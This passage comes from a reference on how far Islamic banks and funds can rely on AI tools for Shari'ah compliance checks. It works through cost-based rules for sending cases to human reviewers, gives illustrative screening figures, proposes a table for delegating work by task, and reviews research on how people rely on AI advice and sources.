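International work on AI in finance may fill some of the gaps. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, proposed 12 sound practices for adopting AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). They cover governance and each stage of developing and using a system. The practices are still under consultation, and a bank could follow general practices of this kind without asking a scholar to assess the tool's answers.

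### Certifying a product or approving each use

A certificate would let many banks share the cost of one large test. Similarly, the IFSB already lets an institution screen investments with an outside list or method that a qualified Shari'ah authority has endorsed. Screening methods also need periodic review, which would be appropriate for an AI tool too.

But a certificate applies only to the version of the tool, the standard and the kind of document that were tested. A tool that passed in Bahrain on AAOIFI's tawarruq rules would wrongly reject some sales in Malaysia, where the bank may act as the customer's agent, and one that passed in Malaysia would clear sales that AAOIFI prohibits. A supplier that pays for its own certificate can also look for a lenient certifier. The IFSB wants a firm that gives an institution outsourced Shari'ah advice to be independent of the institution's external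 Shari'ah auditor. By the same logic, scholars who helped to build a tool shouldn't certify it.

Approving each use separately avoids the mismatch, because a bank's own committee tests the tool on the bank's own files for one named task. The drawback is the amount of scholars' time it takes. If three scholars each spend 20 minutes on each of 300 files, the test takes 300 hours, not counting the time needed to resolve disagreements. A bank with 5,000 contracts a year can probably justify that, because having one scholar read every contract at the same pace would take more than 1,600 hours.

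At a small institution with 200 contracts a year, one scholar could read them all in 67 hours, which is less time than testing the tool alone would take. The institution may also have little access to its scholars. Bank Negara Malaysia lets the Shari'ah committee of an Islamic window, the part of a conventional bank that offers Islamic products, meet as seldom as twice a year.

Regulators make some allowance for size. The IFSB says that supervisors should apply its principles in proportion to an institution's scale and complexity, as long as governance stays robust, and AAOIFI has approved a separate governance standard for windows. But a small bank would still need to check as many files as a large one to rule out a false clearance rate of 1%.

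Ten small institutions that follow the same rules could share the 300-file test, at 30 hours each. One scholar at each institution could then spend another ten hours checking 30 of its own files. Even if those 30 showed no errors, the tool's error rate could still be as high as about 10%, so this check couldn't replace the shared test, but it would probably expose a tool that regularly misread the local template. Each institution would spend 40 hours in total, which saves little time in the first year compared with reading all 200 contracts. The arrangement might save more later if the tool and the rules don't change much.

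Institutions could most easily share a test in a country with a national Shari'ah authority, because the authority's settled answers would apply to all of them. The regulator could hold the test files, keep them secret from suppliers and publish the results by task. It wouldn't have to issue religious rulings, since the authority's scholars would supply the answers. But any fault the shared test missed could affect every institution at once, so each would still need to read some of its own files that the tool had cleared.

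## What would calibrated reliance look like in practice?

A tool should clear a case without human review only if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong clearance, is less than the cost of a review. A tool with high overall accuracy can fail this test, but part of its work may still be safe to use.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a clearance is wrong, L the cost of a false clearance and C the cost of a review. Clearing a case without review costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs C, assuming for now that the reviewer is always right. Skipping the review is therefore cheaper when pL < C, that is, when p < C/L.

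Suppose an Islamic fund manager pays a reviewer 200 ringgit to check one security. A false clearance costs 20,000 ringgit, mostly from selling the holding at a loss and correcting investors' purification reports. The tolerable error rate is 200/20,000, or 1%.

The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to look for the best recognition system. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases and related the error rate to the rejection rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection counts a fifth as much as an error, so the program should answer only if its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. For the fund manager, a review costs a hundredth as much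 as an error, so the tool should answer only if its answer is more than 99% likely to be right.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that more recent research on "learning to defer" also models how well the person who takes over will do. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. If the fund's reviewers catch only 80% of wrong clearances, a review reduces the expected loss by 0.8pL, and the tolerable error rate rises to 1.25%. Poor reviewers can therefore make a mediocre tool look acceptable, though the fund might do better to train its reviewers.

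### Ten thousand securities

The fund manager wants to screen 10,000 securities, of which 1,000 are non-compliant. The tool flags 900 of those and wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 compliant ones. Reviewers check everything it flags. The tool clears the other 8,650, of which 100 (1.16%) are non-compliant. It fails the test, even though 94.5% of its verdicts are correct.

The table compares it with a version that catches 950, again assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

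| | Catches 900 | Catches 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Securities cleared | 8,650 | 8,600 |
| False clearances | 100 | 50 |
| Error rate among clearances | 1.16% | 0.58% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Cost of reviewing flagged securities | 270,000 | 280,000 |
| Cost of false clearances | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total cost in ringgit | 2,270,000 | 1,280,000 |

Reviewing all 10,000 securities by hand would cost 2 million ringgit. The first version is worse than having no tool, and the second saves 720,000 ringgit, although the two versions differ in overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. The tool breaks even at about 914 catches.

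The result also depends on how many non-compliant securities are in the list. If there were 500 instead of 1,000, and the first version still caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the compliant ones, only 0.55% of its clearances would be wrong and it would pass. So a supplier's result on a list with a smaller share of non-compliant securities is a poor guide to the result the fund would get on its own list.

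The fund manager can also accept only some of the first version's clearances. Suppose 7,000 of the cleared securities belong to companies with simple businesses and ratios far below every limit, and only 20 of these clearances are wrong (0.29%). The other 1,650 are close to a limit or have mixed businesses, and 80 are wrong (4.8%). The fund accepts the 7,000 and sends the 1,650 to reviewers along with the 1,350 flagged securities. Reviews cost 600,000 ringgit and false clearances cost 400,000. The total of 1 million is less than the cost of using the stronger version for the whole list.

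### If religious harm has no price

A scholar might object that the harm of leading a believer into riba can't be measured as 20,000 ringgit or any other sum. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) acknowledge in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that, more generally, it is hard to set a cost for rejecting a case when the two harms have "different physical units".

No board can avoid all risk of a false clearance, because scholars also make mistakes. But the objection is right that the 20,000 ringgit covers only financial harm, and a board doesn't have to treat it as the total harm.

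It could set an error limit instead. Franc and colleagues describe one version of the problem in which the program answers as many cases as it can without exceeding a chosen error rate, and another in which it must answer a chosen share of cases with as few errors as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as the cost rule, with the program answering the lowest-risk cases and declining to answer those above a cut-off, and that only the position of the cut-off differs.

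An error limit still implies a trade-off. If reviews cost 200 ringgit and a board wants one for every case with more than a 0.1% chance of error, it is acting as if a false clearance cost 200,000 ringgit. The scholars may reasonably deny that they have put a price on a false clearance, but comparing this figure across products would help them notice if they were far stricter about one than another.

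The board should set an error limit for each type of case as well as for the total. With only an overall limit of 1%, the fund could clear the 7,000 simple securities and about 1,300 of the difficult ones, even though nearly 5% of the clearances in the difficult group are wrong. The low error rate among the simple securities would keep the overall rate within the limit.

A board can also reserve whole classes of cases for itself, however high the tool's confidence score. These could sensibly include new contract templates, unfinished property and any product the board has never ruled on. An error limit would be of little use for these cases because nobody has enough similar ones to measure the error rate.

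### If the tool's probabilities are wrong

The cost rule works only if p is roughly right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

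Suppose the first version of the tool reports 99.5% confidence for every security it clears. The fund manager would expect about 43 false clearances among the 8,650 and skip the reviews, but there are actually 100. Such overconfidence is a realistic worry, given the calibration results described earlier.

The fund should therefore estimate p from a blind test of the tool on similar cases and use the upper end of the range the test supports. The 2000 paper proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. The fund could likewise set a stricter threshold for companies with mixed businesses than for simple ones.

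The cost of a false clearance is uncertain too. At 15,000 ringgit, the tolerable error rate would be 1.33% and the first version would pass. At 40,000, it would be 0.5% and even the second version would fail. If reasonable estimates lead to opposite decisions, the fund should keep the reviews until it knows more.

### Delegating by task

The five kinds of task from the start of this reference warrant different amounts of delegation. The table is a proposal for a board to adapt, and its figures are illustrative.

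| Task | What the tool may do | Who decides | What triggers escalation | Evidence for more or less delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating an amount | Calculate and report the result, using ordinary code for the arithmetic | The board chooses the formula, and the tool applies it | A missing input, or an amount that the user hasn't confirmed | More if results match hand calculations on varied cases. Less if the tool often extracts the wrong inputs |
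| Applying a threshold | Clear cases far from the limit | The board approves the method, and reviewers decide close cases | A ratio within two points of the limit, estimated revenue or a mixed business | More if audits of clearances stay below the error limit. Less after a change of rule or data supplier |
| Checking fixed clauses | Clear unaltered copies of an approved template, and mark changes in other contracts | A reviewer decides on any altered contract | Conflicting clauses, an unreadable page, or a missing purchase date | More if the tool finds defects that testers planted. Less if it misses a real one |
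| Classifying new facts | Set out the facts, suggest a category and give the case against it | A qualified reviewer, or the committee if precedents conflict | Every case goes to a person | More drafting if the tool matches the committee about as often as scholars match each other. Less if its drafts leave out relevant facts |
| Issuing a new ruling | Find sources and draft arguments | The Shari'ah board | Every case goes to the board | Good drafts justify more research work, but no test score transfers the decision |

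The triggers also need testing. If most of a tool's false clearances are far from every limit, a trigger based on closeness to a limit sends the wrong cases to reviewers.

### A share, a mortgage and a sukuk

If a company only makes tiles and its debt is 12% of its market value, below the 30% limit, the tool can clear it using the board's approved method. The fund's reviewers would see the case only in a random audit. If the company then buys a hotel, the tool should stop relying on the old verdict and send the case to a reviewer, even if the debt ratio hasn't changed.

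Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot, "Is my mortgage halal?" People use "mortgage" for both an interest-bearing loan and an Islamic house purchase, so the chatbot first has to find out which she means. If it is an interest-bearing loan, the chatbot can report that the bank's committee prohibits it. Some scholars make an exception for Muslims who have no other way to buy a home, but a scholar should decide whether she qualifies.

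If the bank is selling her the house through murabaha, the chatbot can explain the committee's rules and check the offer against them, but it can't confirm that the contract is valid unless it is told when the bank bought the house. The murabaha house sale described earlier put up to 200,000 ringgit of profit at risk, so if a scholar's review costs 200 ringgit, the tolerable error rate is 0.1%. No published test shows that a chatbot is that accurate, so the bank should have a qualified person check her file before she signs.

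The bank can't estimate the tool's error rate on a new sukuk structure because there are no similar past cases to test it on, so the board has to decide. Suppose a board's review costs 100,000 ringgit and a false clearance would cost 50 million. The tolerable error rate is then 0.2%, and a tool would have to judge about 1,500 similar structures without a mistake to show that it meets that rate.

The tool can take on more once the board has ruled. If the board approves the sukuk on condition that leased buildings stay above half of the asset pool, the tool can check the percentage each month, because this means comparing a figure with a fixed threshold. A request from the issuer to add a different kind of asset would go back to the board.

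### What users should see

Before she signs, the customer with the murabaha offer could see something like this:

- **Standard:** the bank's Shari'ah committee, home purchase rules, January 2026 edition.
- **Source:** clause 4 of her offer, next to the sentence in the rules about the bank owning the house first. The bank has checked that the quoted sentence is real and current.
- **Missing fact:** the date on which the bank bought the house.
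- **Disagreement:** some scholars don't accept that her earlier promise to buy can bind her, but this committee does.
- **Scholar:** a button that sends the offer and this summary to the Shari'ah department, with the expected waiting time.

There is some evidence that showing sources helps people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented model. Participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer. Adding clickable sources reduced this to 68.2%, while adding an explanation raised it to 82.8%. With both, the figure was 76.9%, so an explanation undid most of the benefit of the sources.

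Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the model was wrong. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Invented citations might well do harm, so the bank has to check citations before displaying them.

Most people don't open the sources they are given. In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question, but they may have been more careful anyway. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform studied, yet remained satisfied.

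In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people agreed with an AI's advice 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they didn't. They chose whether to use it, so the evidence may not have caused the difference, and lower agreement is an improvement only if the advice was wrong. Still, these studies together are a reason to put the relevant sentence on the screen instead of behind a link.

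A tool should also make contradictions easy to see. Kim and colleagues found that participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. Only three of the answers contained contradictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For a contract reviewer, the tool could show two conflicting clauses side by side.

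The customer's display has no confidence percentage, partly because people interpret such figures differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer. In their experiment with 5,151 people, both confidence labels and sources had small effects on how people perceived a response, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. A figure such as "72% compliant" also gives the customer nothing to act on, unlike a message such as "The purchase date is missing".

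Disagreement is harder to display well. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), only six physicians complained that it was confusing or frustrating when an AI suggested several conflicting treatments, but a customer who sees three rulings with equal prominence could react the same way. She would probably find the display easier to use if it showed her own board's ruling first and the others below it. A board member considering a new product should see all the positions in full.

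### What happens when the tool passes a case on

When an AI tool declines to give a verdict, people may not decide the case as they would have without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients whose breathing difficulties had up to three causes. An AI either showed all its predictions or hid the ones likely to be wrong and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

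| On cases where the AI was likely to be wrong | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still failed to give needed treatments more often than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction to mean the condition was absent, even though all had confirmed that they understood the message.

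A Shari'ah reviewer could make a similar mistake if a tool assesses nine clauses and leaves the tenth blank. The clinical percentages don't transfer to contracts, but this type of error is worrying because missing a needed treatment resembles missing a defect. The tool should label the tenth clause "not checked" and require the reviewer to record a decision on it. Experience with such tools might also help. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used them and by two among those who had, although the researchers didn't test that difference for statistical significance.

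An AI may benefit experienced reviewers by sometimes declining to give advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people who considered themselves experts became less willing to accept advice from an AI that always gave it, and abstention seemed to counter this. This would help a Shari'ah board only if the advice its members then accepted was good.

### How many cases can reviewers handle?

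The figure of 200 ringgit per review applies only if a reviewer is available. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) criticises models that treat human review as having a fixed cost, because most organisations have a fixed team that can handle only so many cases. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of referring a case to experts depends on how busy they are. Delays also affect customers, since a house buyer who has to sign on Friday gains little from a scholar's answer the following Monday.

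Tired reviewers also make more mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) points out that fixed thresholds can send equally difficult cases to fresh and exhausted reviewers. Spreading difficult files through the day would be a simple precaution, though the paper's method instead adjusts how many cases are referred as the reviewer's workload grows.

Under the selective plan, reviewers must check 3,000 of the 10,000 securities. At half an hour each, that takes 1,500 hours, compared with 5,000 for checking them all. Suppose the team can check only 2,500 securities before the next list is due. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this kind of problem, in which the limit is the number of doubtful cases people can process. The best use of the team is to check the riskiest 2,500 first.

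If the fund then clears the remaining 500 without a review, about 24 of them will be non-compliant, at a cost of some 485,000 ringgit. This assumes that they come from the difficult group and that the tool can't tell which are riskier. Treating them as non-compliant until somebody checks them would avoid those errors, but the fund would miss some lawful investments. Paying reviewers overtime may be better, because each review in that group prevents about 970 ringgit of expected loss. The fund could pay more than four times the usual price for a review and still save money.
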